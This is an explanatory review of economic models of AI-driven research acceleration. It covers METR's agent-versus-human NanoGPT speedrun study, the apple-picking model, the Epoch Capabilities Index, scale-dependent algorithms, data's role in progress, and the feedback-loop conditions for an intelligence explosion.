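Other sciences have more experience with machines becoming vastly better at part of the work. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the task model to research in any field. A lab can divide a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. In the model, the speed of progress depends on how many tasks machines do, how well they do them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

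In the main examples, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and machines account for a third of research spending. If machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. Part of that gain comes from spending the savings on more staff, so a lab that couldn't hire more people would speed up by a factor of 1.5. If AI did only half the machine tasks and the rest still needed ordinary equipment, infinitely productive AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.44.

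Automating more tasks makes a much bigger difference. If infinitely productive machines took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, progress could be up to four times as fast, and if they took over 90%, it could be 225 times as fast. In these examples, a tenfold acceleration is impossible until machines take over about half of the human tasks, however intelligent they are. Once they do 80%, they need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines to reach that tenfold acceleration.

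These results support the reply by Davidson and colleagues, in that the spread of automation can overcome complementarity. They also count against the expectation that a very intelligent AI with a narrow range of skills will transform research.

The case for a $\sigma$ of about 0.5 rests partly on a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about 0.5. Labour inputs appeared to be complements in every field. However, they measured how the abilities of different people combine in a team, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also points out that regressions that would take an economist a lifetime by hand now take a computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

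AI research may be less constrained than most of these fields. Jones suggests that a superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all tasks are cognitive. Fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development, would gain much less. AI research is software design that depends on experiments, so its gain could fall anywhere between the two.

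### Agents and people on the same problem

METR (2026) directly measured how much research a dollar buys from people and from AI agents. Its July study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. One of their inventions, an optimiser called Muon, is now widely used to train much larger models.

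To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their improvements. Together, these took about 140 hours and sped up training by 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1% speedup. METR also used a language model to estimate the hours behind each record from the code and discussions. After correcting for the model's tendency to underestimate, METR found that each 1% took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

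The estimate may be too low. One contributor had spent another 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas, or about 28 hours for each of that person's 18 records. The estimate also leaves out most of the work behind ideas from published research. But the effort needed for a 1% speedup seemed to stay about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the Jones equation, this implies a $\beta$ near zero, although METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

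The researchers then ran six AI models as autonomous agents, starting from the record set in March 2026. Each agent had 32 H100 chips and a budget of up to about $10,000 over five days for both the model and its experiments. The researchers then rechecked the agents' solutions, because training times vary by chance and an agent can mistake a lucky run for an improvement.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have achieved nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 sped up training by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. METR summarises each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same speedup. Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it the human is. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

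| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

These figures also show where the agents' returns flattened. At each horizon, the agent's speedup equals its spending divided by the human cost of 1%, so GPT-5.5 had gained about 0.92% after spending $2,300 and 0.94% after $9,400. At the estimated human rate, the extra $7,100 would have paid for a further speedup of nearly 3%.

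The agents spent around 70% to 90% of their money on experiments. The researchers think a better setup would make the agents cheaper but probably wouldn't raise the speedup they eventually reach. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs." GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small adjustments to settings. Its best idea was a faster way of loading the training data, which it found by timing each step.

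The study covers a single small problem, and the starting code already included some improvements by AI. It also leaves out people working with AI, who might do better than either alone. But Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that the pattern is general. Agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Spending on agents therefore solves many problems cheaply, but beyond that point more spending doesn't help.

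### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this pattern by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but an agent can reach only the lowest ones, a share $h$ of the total. Let $x_L$ and $x_N$ be the amounts spent on people and agents, and let $q_L$ and $q_N$ be the rates at which each finds the apples within its reach. The share of apples left on the tree is

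$$h\,e^{-q_L x_L - q_N x_N} + (1-h)\,e^{-q_L x_L}.$$

The first term represents the low apples, which people and agents are both picking, and the second represents the high apples, which only people can pick. If agents find apples faster for the same money, they lead at first. But agents working alone always leave at least a fraction $1-h$ of the apples, so people eventually overtake them.

A lab that wants the most apples for its money should start with agents and switch to people once a dollar buys the same from either. Provided agents are the better buy at the start, the switch comes when spending on agents reaches

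$$\frac{1}{q_N} \ln\left(\frac{h\,(q_N - q_L)}{(1-h)\,q_L}\right).$$

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The lab should switch from agents to people when the agents have picked eight-ninths of the apples within their reach, or 44% of the whole tree. Getting that far with people alone would have cost about 2.7 times as much. Whatever its budget, the lab should spend no more on agents than it takes to reach that point, and spend the rest on people.

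Running a second copy of the same agent doesn't help much, since it looks for the same improvements as the first. For the same reason, an agent will seem weaker if it starts from code that other agents have already improved, as the agents in the speedrun did, than if it starts from code that only people have worked on.

Complementarity in the CES model also makes the returns to AI labour fall, but the implications for people differ. Research slows because agents have to wait for human work, so adding agents makes each researcher more valuable. In the apple-picking model, agents don't need people. They finish the work they can do, and people then carry on removing the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar as before. Each new agent therefore brings a single jump in progress instead of a lasting acceleration.

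The difference arises because the apple-picking model tracks which improvements remain. The Jones equation combines all past discoveries into one number, $A$, which doesn't show whether agents could find the next ones. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that whether agents can find them varies between parts of AI development. Agents can test changes to prompts and tools cheaply, so they may find many improvements there. In pre-training, it is expensive to learn whether an idea works at scale, and more of the remaining improvements may be hard to find.

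The model leaves out several things that could keep agents useful for longer. A human discovery might create new easy improvements for agents to find, such as settings to tune in a new optimiser. People also use AI to speed up their own work. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, which could have the opposite effect.

In a second version of the model, the improvements that one generation of agents and people find help to build the next generation of agents, and so determine how difficult an improvement those agents can find. Progress can then continue without people if enough improvements are just too difficult for the current agents. In terms of METR's time horizon, each doubling of the agents' horizon would have to yield enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. If there are fewer improvements at higher levels of difficulty, each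 generation gains less than the last, and the lab still needs people to find the rest.

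## How algorithms, compute and data produce capabilities

Better algorithms can speed up later research only if they make AI systems more capable. The second production function describes this step:

$$C = F(A \times T,\ D).$$

Capabilities depend on effective compute ($A \times T$) and on data ($D$). Cunningham and colleagues do not choose a formula for $F$, but they assume that $A$ and $T$ matter only through their product.

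Under that assumption, doubling $A$ has the same effect on capabilities as doubling $T$, because either change doubles effective compute. The two elasticities are therefore equal:

$$\varepsilon_{C,A} = \varepsilon_{C,T}.$$

This is useful because nobody can observe $A$ directly, but researchers can train models of several sizes with the same algorithms and measure how much the extra compute helps. If the elasticities are equal, they can use that measurement to infer how much an improvement in algorithms would help.

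Scaling laws summarise experiments of this kind. In the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, a language model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) depends on its number of parameters, $P$, and on the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, $D$. With the constants used in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, it reads

$$\text{loss} = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{P^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

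Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.69, since text is never fully predictable. Training takes about $6PD$ calculations, so $T$ already reflects the amount of data. When a lab splits its compute well between a larger model and more text, ten times as much compute removes about 30% of the loss above 1.69. $D$ matters separately when a lab runs out of good text, because in this formula the lab can then only enlarge the model, which leaves the last term unchanged.

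### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks measure what a model can do more directly than loss does, but each one covers a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of that scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

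The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\text{ECI} - d)}},$$

where $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $s$ is its slope. A model whose ECI equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score climbs from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

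A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

The units are arbitrary, because adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score. Epoch AI fixes the scale of the index, which has no maximum, by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

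The calculation uses no information about training compute or release dates, so the method doesn't force the ECI to rise steadily with compute. But it reduces all abilities to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. When labs train their models for the tests, this also distorts the index, as it does the benchmark scores.

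### What a slope of 6.5 means

Cunningham and colleagues define $C$ as $e^{\text{ECI}}$, so the ECI is the natural logarithm of $C$. The elasticity of capabilities to effective compute is the number of ECI points a model gains when the logarithm of effective compute rises by one. A regression of the ECI on the logarithm of training compute across many models gives a slope of about 6.5. Since $\ln 10$ is about 2.3, a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, and a doubling adds 4.5. At that slope, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to a 22-fold increase in effective compute.

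Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index launched, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a fifteen-point gain would be three doublings, taking an agent from one-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks.

The true slope may be lower than 6.5. Newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute, so a simple comparison across models can attribute algorithmic improvements to compute. Like Whitfill and colleagues, Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models within families, in this case three generations of Meta's Llama. Their average slope converts to roughly four or five ECI points, or 9 to 11 points for ten times more compute. Time horizon measurements also suggest a lower slope. A slope of 6.5 implies that 1% more compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.9%, twice what Whitfill and colleagues measured. But both lower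 estimates rest on only a few models.

The choice of units does not affect the strength of the feedback loop. Suppose each ECI point raises research effort by 10%. A 1% rise in $A$ then raises $C$ by 0.065 points, which raises research effort by 0.65%. If Epoch AI had put 40 points between its two reference models instead of 20, the slope would be 13, but each point would raise research effort by only 5%, so the same rise in $A$ would still raise research effort by 0.65%. By contrast, a slope of 4.5 on the existing scale would mean that algorithms have less effect on capabilities, and the loop would be about a third weaker.

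### Does the slope stay the same?

The superelasticity is the percentage change in $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ when $A$ rises by 1%. It matters because algorithms could improve faster and faster while capabilities did not. With training compute fixed, the growth rate of capabilities is

$$g_C = \varepsilon_{C,A} \times g_A.$$

If the superelasticity is $-0.5$ and $A$ triples every year, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ falls by about 42% a year, so the growth rate of $A$ would have to rise by 73% a year to keep capabilities growing steadily. A hard ceiling on capabilities would have a stronger effect, because $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ would fall to zero.

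Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero. When they plot the ECI against the logarithm of training compute, the points lie close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude, so the slope has hardly changed. But the data cover only the amounts of compute that labs have already used, so they can't rule out a ceiling at higher levels of compute.

The scale on which the line is straight also matters. If $C$ were the ECI itself instead of its exponential, the elasticity would be 6.5 divided by the ECI, so it would fall as models improve. The choice of scale therefore partly determines whether capabilities accelerate, but it doesn't affect whether $A$ accelerates.

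A more serious problem is that the straight line shows what happens when labs add compute, so it is evidence about better algorithms only if algorithms and compute are interchangeable.

### Algorithms that need scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. They then trained models of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see whether the efficiency gains grew with scale.

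Most of the algorithmic improvements tested did not bring larger efficiency gains at greater scale. A modern transformer and a "retro" one, in which researchers had reversed four improvements made since 2017, improved with compute at almost the same rate. Older LSTM networks improved more slowly, so the transformer's advantage over them grew. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ calculations, the 2023 budget implied by the trend among notable models (not just the largest ones). They estimated that even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at that scale.

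Gundlach and colleagues also identified a second change that depends on scale. Around 2022, labs learned from the Chinchilla law that they had been training models that were too large on too little text. Correcting this saved a factor of about 3.7 in compute at the same 2023 budget. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together account for 88% of the total gain that the researchers could explain.

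Cunningham and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. The frontier figure matches the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues for pre-training. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, the lower rate would multiply efficiency by less than 100 and the higher by more than 20,000. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only a 3,360-fold gain, or 2.1 times a year.

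Even that number is very uncertain, because it is extrapolated from tiny experiments to runs at least ten thousand times larger. When the researchers changed the difference between the two scaling exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The evidence that transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs is much stronger than the evidence for the size of the gain.

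If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, a lab that stopped adding compute would see much slower progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient for labs whose training runs kept growing, doubling in efficiency every 7 months. For someone who stayed at $10^{18}$ calculations per run, efficiency doubled every 13 months and rose only 155-fold, with nearly all of the gain coming from the switch to transformers.

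This also breaks the equality between the two elasticities. Scaling experiments still measure $\varepsilon_{C,T}$, but they no longer reveal $\varepsilon_{C,A}$. The extreme case $C = \min(A, T) \times T$ shows how large the error could be:

| | When $A$ is below $T$ | When $A$ is above $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | $A \times T$ | $T^2$ |
| Elasticity to algorithms | 1 | 0 |
| Elasticity to training compute | 1 | 2 |

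When a lab's algorithms are ahead of its compute $T$, its capabilities $C$ equal $T^2$, and finding new algorithms doesn't raise them. If $T$ quadruples in a year, capabilities rise 16-fold. An economist who assumed that $C = A \times T$ would divide out the fourfold rise in compute and conclude that algorithms had also become four times as good, even if nobody had discovered anything. The economist might then wrongly predict that AI researchers could keep capabilities growing without more chips.

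### Could labs redirect their research?

Labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scales because they expected to have more and more compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a lab has little reason to look for algorithms it doesn't have enough compute to run, and couldn't test them if it found them. A lab with fixed compute might instead look for ways to get more from small training runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. Past progress at small scales would then be a low estimate of what labs could achieve there if they tried.

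The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support for this. Its contributors aimed only to make one small training run faster, and they sped it up roughly fivefold each year, far more than 1.5 times. But the contest measures time rather than the number of calculations, so some of the improvement may have come from using the chips better. Nobody has shown that a whole lab could get similar gains in general capabilities.

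In *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, Anson Ho describes two ways around a shortage of training compute. Researchers could find algorithms that get far more out of the largest training runs they can already do, or they could find many improvements that work at every scale. Ho suspects that both are hard, since people would otherwise have found more of them already. This argument is weaker if people haven't been looking, and it may not apply to AI systems that are much better at research than people.

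Forethought's essay adds that scale dependence could make progress at fixed compute faster than historical rates would suggest. If larger runs make new kinds of algorithms possible, a lab whose compute stops growing at a very large scale may still have many left to find. Historical rates of progress at $10^{18}$ calculations would be little help in estimating how many.

### Better data or better use of data?

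The possible role of data, like scale dependence, is a reason to doubt that algorithms alone can keep raising capabilities. Ho notes that models kept improving in the year before the February 2026 essay, although training compute grew little. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain this, but better data could.

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data explain most of the progress people attribute to algorithms. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but scores far higher on benchmarks. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions like those in the benchmarks. Labs also pay experts to write examples and build practice environments for specific skills.

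Millidge relied mainly on experience in the field and proposed a direct test, which was to train old and new kinds of models on old and new data with the same amount of compute. Patel and Han later ran a very similar test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They combined a published training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public text collection from each year, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ calculations, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

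Those gains overlap. Multiplied together, they would make training 44 times as efficient, but switching to both the new recipe and the new data made it only about 15 times as efficient. The result may be specific to small models, which have little capacity to spare for useless text. A large model can learn from mediocre text without losing much, and strict filtering may leave too little text to train it on. Patel and Han also point out that many algorithmic advances made large training runs possible, a benefit that experiments with small runs can't measure.

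Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper supports a different view, in which better algorithms let models learn more from the same data. Its statistical model estimates efficiency gains for data and parameters separately, and nearly all the gains were in data efficiency. Of the total improvement between a 2012 language model and GPT-2, for example, 22% came from greater data efficiency, 3% from greater parameter efficiency, and the rest from larger models and datasets. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a reason to think that a shortage of data might not hold AI back.

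The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the statistical model can't distinguish between algorithms learning more from the same text and the text itself getting better. If the text got better, the same results would support Millidge's view. Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, has since said that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes led to most of the gains being attributed to parameters instead.

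If a lab had a trillion tokens of good text and couldn't get more, the data term in the Chinchilla formula would be 0.18, so even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.87. An algorithm that made each token as useful as ten would roughly halve that term. If research kept producing such algorithms, it could bring the loss ever closer to the formula's minimum of 1.69, and a shortage of data would not permanently limit capabilities.

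If most past gains came from better data, the lab can't count on this, because much of the measured growth in $A$ would have been growth in $D$, and $A$ would grow more slowly once better data ran out. Patel and Han note that most of the text collections they tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much a lab can improve its selection from a fixed archive.

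Other kinds of data may be easier to expand. Cunningham and colleagues regard filtering web text as a one-time gain, but they think AI systems could help design the practice environments that labs use in post-training. Ho suggests that better environments might even be enough for an explosion. Millidge is more doubtful, because covering every human skill with expert examples and purpose-built environments would be slow and extremely expensive, even with AI's help.

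## The loop between algorithms and capabilities

When capable AI systems do part of the research, the production functions for algorithmic efficiency and capabilities form a loop. Progress then speeds up by itself only if the loop's effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Multiplying along paths and adding them up

Cunningham and colleagues draw their models as graphs. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means the first is an input to the second. The strength of an arrow is an elasticity. In the simplest version of the loop, one arrow runs directly from $A$ to $\dot{A}$, because past discoveries affect how easy the next ones are. $A$ also affects $\dot{A}$ through capabilities, with one arrow from $A$ to $C$ and another from $C$ to $\dot{A}$.

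To find the strength of a path, multiply the elasticities along it. Suppose 1% more $A$ raises $C$ by 2%, and each 1% rise in $C$ raises $\dot{A}$ by 0.3%. Then 1% more $A$ raises $\dot{A}$ by 0.6% through capabilities. If the direct path contributes another 0.5%, the total effect is 1.1%. In general, the total is

$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}.$$

Progress accelerates without more people or compute when this total exceeds one. The threshold is one because the growth rate of $A$ is $\dot{A}/A$. If $A$ rises by 1% and $\dot{A}$ rises by 1.1%, the growth rate goes up by about 0.1%. If $\dot{A}$ rises by only 0.9%, the growth rate falls.

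Without help from AI, only the direct path remains. Its strength in the Jones equation is $1-\beta$, which exceeds one only if ideas get easier to find ($\beta < 0$). Studies have estimated this strength to be well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and below one in software. With compute and staff fixed, any acceleration therefore has to come from the path through capabilities.

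When the total is constant, a tenfold rise in $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $10^{\text{total}-1}$. The table also shows how long each successive doubling of $A$ takes if the first takes 12 months.

| Total elasticity | Growth rate after a tenfold rise in $A$ | First three doublings (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 times the starting rate | 12, 13.8, 15.8 |
| 1 | Unchanged | 12, 12, 12 |
| 1.2 | 1.58 times the starting rate | 12, 10.4, 9.1 |

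These differences would be hard to see in a year or two of data, but they compound. After a thousandfold rise in $A$, the growth rate is a quarter of its starting level if the total is 0.8, and four times that level if the total is 1.2. If the total stayed at 1.2, $A$ would reach infinity in just under eight years.

### Why acceleration may not last

The total is unlikely to stay constant, since the elasticities in it depend on how much of each input a lab has. If the total starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 with every tenfold rise in $A$, the growth rate peaks at 1.58 times its starting level when $A$ has risen 100-fold. It returns to its starting level when $A$ has risen 10,000-fold, and keeps falling after that.

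Bottlenecks in human judgement, experiments or data could each cause such a fall. Even without them, physical limits on computation would eventually cause one, so Forethought describes any period of acceleration as one part of an S-shaped curve. But a temporary acceleration could still matter a great deal. In the example, algorithms become 100 times as efficient before the growth rate peaks.

The total can also rise. When AI can do only a few research tasks, better models add little to research effort. As it learns to do more of them, $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}$ may increase, and a loop that was below the threshold could cross it.

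Capabilities accelerate along with $A$ only if the total plus the superelasticity exceeds one. If the superelasticity were $-0.5$, for example, a total of 1.2 would not be enough, because the sum would be 0.7.

### Three factors to measure

Nobody can observe $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}$ directly, so Cunningham and colleagues break the condition into parts that are easier to measure. They assume that capabilities affect $\dot{A}$ only by raising research effort, $R$. Since 1% more research effort raises $\dot{A}$ by $\lambda$%, this means that $\varepsilon_{\dot{A},C} = \lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,C}$. With $1-\beta$ for the direct path, the condition becomes

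$$1-\beta + \lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Moving $\beta$ to the right side and then dividing by it (assuming it is positive) gives

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1,$$

where $r = \lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research.

A lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually raises $A$ by $r$%. The higher $A$ raises capabilities, which in turn raise research effort. If this further rise in research effort is more than 1%, the loop amplifies the original change. For example, if a 1% rise in $A$ raised research effort by 0.65%, progress would accelerate only if $r$ were above about 1.5 (1/0.65).

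The middle factor depends on how much labs use AI for research. Cunningham and colleagues suppose that AI labour is $N = K C^{\gamma}$, so a 1% rise in capabilities adds as much AI labour as running $\gamma$% more copies of the model. If labs minimise their costs, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is then $\gamma$ times the share of research spending used to run AI researchers. A lab that spends almost nothing on them has a weak loop, even if its models are very capable.

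*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assumes that research effort grows in proportion to $A$ when AI does all the research and nothing else limits it. The last two factors then multiply to one, and the condition simplifies to $r > 1$. Much of the debate about software-driven explosions is therefore about the value of $r$.

The speed of the acceleration depends on $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately. Chan and colleagues average estimates for three fields of AI research and get a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01. The total elasticity under full automation is $1-\beta+\lambda$, or 1.39, so each doubling of $A$ takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a $\lambda$ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles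 research output, whereas most models assume that researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With $\lambda$ at 1 and the same $r$, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months.

The three-factor condition also assumes that human and AI effort meet the same diminishing returns. If AI systems run out of discoveries within their reach sooner than people do, as METR's experiments with agents suggest, the historical $r$ is too high for a lab that relies on AI systems.

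### Inference efficiency as a second stock

$A$ measures how efficiently a lab can train a model. The number of AI researchers the lab can run depends on inference efficiency, the amount of work a model of given quality does per unit of inference compute. Chan and colleagues point out that better inference efficiency gives a lab proportionally more AI researchers, while better training efficiency gives it more capable ones. They call it "potentially questionable" to assume that this greater capability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers.

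In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues avoid this assumption by giving inference efficiency its own stock, $A_I$. Effective inference compute is $A_I$ multiplied by inference compute, $K$. It speeds up research on both training and inference, as do more capable models. Each stock therefore affects how fast both stocks improve.

Let $e_{XY}$ be the total elasticity of improvements in stock $X$ with respect to the level of stock $Y$, adding up every path between them. For example, $e_{AI}$ is the percentage rise in $\dot{A}$ when inference efficiency rises by 1%. Each stock's growth rate then changes as follows:

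$$\text{growth rate of } g_A = (e_{AA} - 1)\,g_A + e_{AI}\,g_I$$

$$\text{growth rate of } g_I = e_{IA}\,g_A + (e_{II} - 1)\,g_I$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of training efficiency and $g_I$ that of inference efficiency. Suppose $e_{AA}$ and $e_{II}$ are both below one, so neither stock would accelerate if the other stood still. Training efficiency accelerates only if inference efficiency grows fast enough to help it, which requires

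$$\frac{g_I}{g_A} > \frac{1-e_{AA}}{e_{AI}}.$$

Inference efficiency accelerates only if it isn't growing too fast compared with training efficiency:

$$\frac{g_I}{g_A} < \frac{e_{IA}}{1-e_{II}}.$$

Some ratio of growth rates satisfies both requirements if the lower limit is below the upper one, that is, if

$$(1-e_{AA})(1-e_{II}) < e_{AI}\,e_{IA}.$$

With constant elasticities, the ratio moves to a value between these limits, and both stocks then accelerate. The left side of the condition is the product of the amounts by which each stock's own loops fall short of one, and the right side is the product of the cross-effects. Davidson and colleagues derived a general version for any number of connected fields of research.

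Cross-effects can determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose each stock's own loops total 0.8, and a 1% rise in either stock raises improvements in the other by 0.3%. If only training efficiency rose by 1%, its improvements would rise by 0.8% and its growth would slow down. If both stocks rose by 1%, improvements in each would rise by 1.1% and growth would speed up. With cross-effects of only 0.1, the same rise in both stocks would raise improvements in each by 0.9%, and growth in both would slow down.

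The help has to go in both directions. If extra AI researchers did nothing for training research, $e_{AI}$ would be zero, and progress in inference could not make training efficiency or capabilities accelerate. Inference efficiency might still accelerate on its own, which would let the lab run more and more copies of its models, but the models wouldn't improve any faster. Cunningham and colleagues think the inference loop is currently weak, because the returns from agents flatten quickly as labs spend more on them.

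### When the weaker effect decides

In the two-stock condition, a strong loop can make up for a weak one. Tadepalli (2026) reaches a different conclusion in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* by modelling research tasks explicitly. In that model, AI progress raises both the share of tasks AI can do, $f$, and the amount of AI labour a lab gets from a fixed stock of inference compute. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ below one.

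Suppose each 1% improvement in AI technology reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by $\mu$% and raises AI labour by $\eta$%. Lasting acceleration requires both

$$\frac{\lambda\,\eta}{\beta} > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\lambda\,\mu}{(1-\sigma)\,\beta} > 1.$$

If AI labour grows quickly but automation spreads slowly, research effort is limited by the tasks left to people. This limit rises by $\mu/(1-\sigma)$% for each 1% improvement in technology. With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and $\mu$ at 0.4, it rises by only 0.8%, however large $\eta$ is. If automation spreads quickly but AI labour grows slowly, the lab has to spread a limited AI workforce over more tasks, and its research effort can't exceed $L + N$, the total supply of human and AI labour.

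The two results are compatible, because Cunningham and colleagues' condition applies to the elasticities at one moment. While research is short of both automation and AI labour, progress in either one helps, and the effects add up. As one outgrows the other, its elasticity falls towards zero because the two are complements, until only the slower one matters. Tadepalli therefore counts only acceleration that persists as technology keeps improving.

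In this model, AI never does every task, but growth can still become infinite in finite time if the remaining human share shrinks fast enough. In Tadepalli's simulations, with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, both conditions hold 49% of the time, and AI labour is the weaker side in 80% of cases. But the model leaves out experimental and training compute, so it can't show whether a shortage of either would stop the acceleration.

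### Delays between a gain and its use

In all of these equations, a better algorithm speeds up research as soon as it exists. In practice, a lab first has to test the algorithm, train a model with it and put that model to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adds a delay, $\tau$, between a gain in capability and its effect on research.

In Burtsev's model, the recursive reproduction number is the ratio of how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity to how much harder it makes further progress. The first effect includes only the part of the potential gain that survives testing, training and deployment, so a lab with slow or unreliable evaluation could have a weak loop despite excellent AI researchers. In the notation used here, the first effect is $\lambda\,\varepsilon_{R,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$ and the second is $\beta$, so the reproduction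 number is the product of the three factors above.

The threshold is still one with the delay. At that threshold, the feedback from a small gain exactly offsets the extra difficulty the gain creates, so the gain stays the same size over time. Feedback from the gain of six months ago therefore equals feedback from today's gain.

Above the threshold, the delay slows the acceleration. Suppose the reproduction number is 1.2, $A$ triples every year and $\beta$ is 1. If a discovery puts a lab 1% ahead of where it would otherwise have been, a year later the lead is about 1.25% if there is no delay, but only about 1.14% with a six-month delay. Faster research makes the lead grow faster, up to a limit of 1.2 times per delay, or 1.44 times a year when the delay is six months. A lab can raise that limit only by shortening the delay or increasing the reproduction number.

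It might therefore be hard to tell from the speed of progress whether a lab has crossed the threshold. A lab that has just crossed it may seem to be making ordinary progress, while a lab with a weak loop could progress quickly because it keeps hiring people and buying chips.

Feedback can also save a lot of time when its reproduction number stays below the threshold of one. Burtsev simulated progress towards a fixed limit, with a delay of six months and research that becomes much harder near the limit. Reaching 80% of the limit took 96 years without feedback, 74 years with feedback that always stayed below the threshold, 25 years when the number rose modestly above one for a while, and 5 years with the strongest feedback. In every case the number fell back towards zero near the limit. Burtsev chose the strengths of feedback to illustrate different patterns, so the years are not forecasts.

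Burtsev also finds that labs, like the two stocks, can push each other over the threshold. Several labs that each have a reproduction number below one might still accelerate together because they learn from each other's discoveries. Data from a single lab could then make acceleration look less likely than it is.

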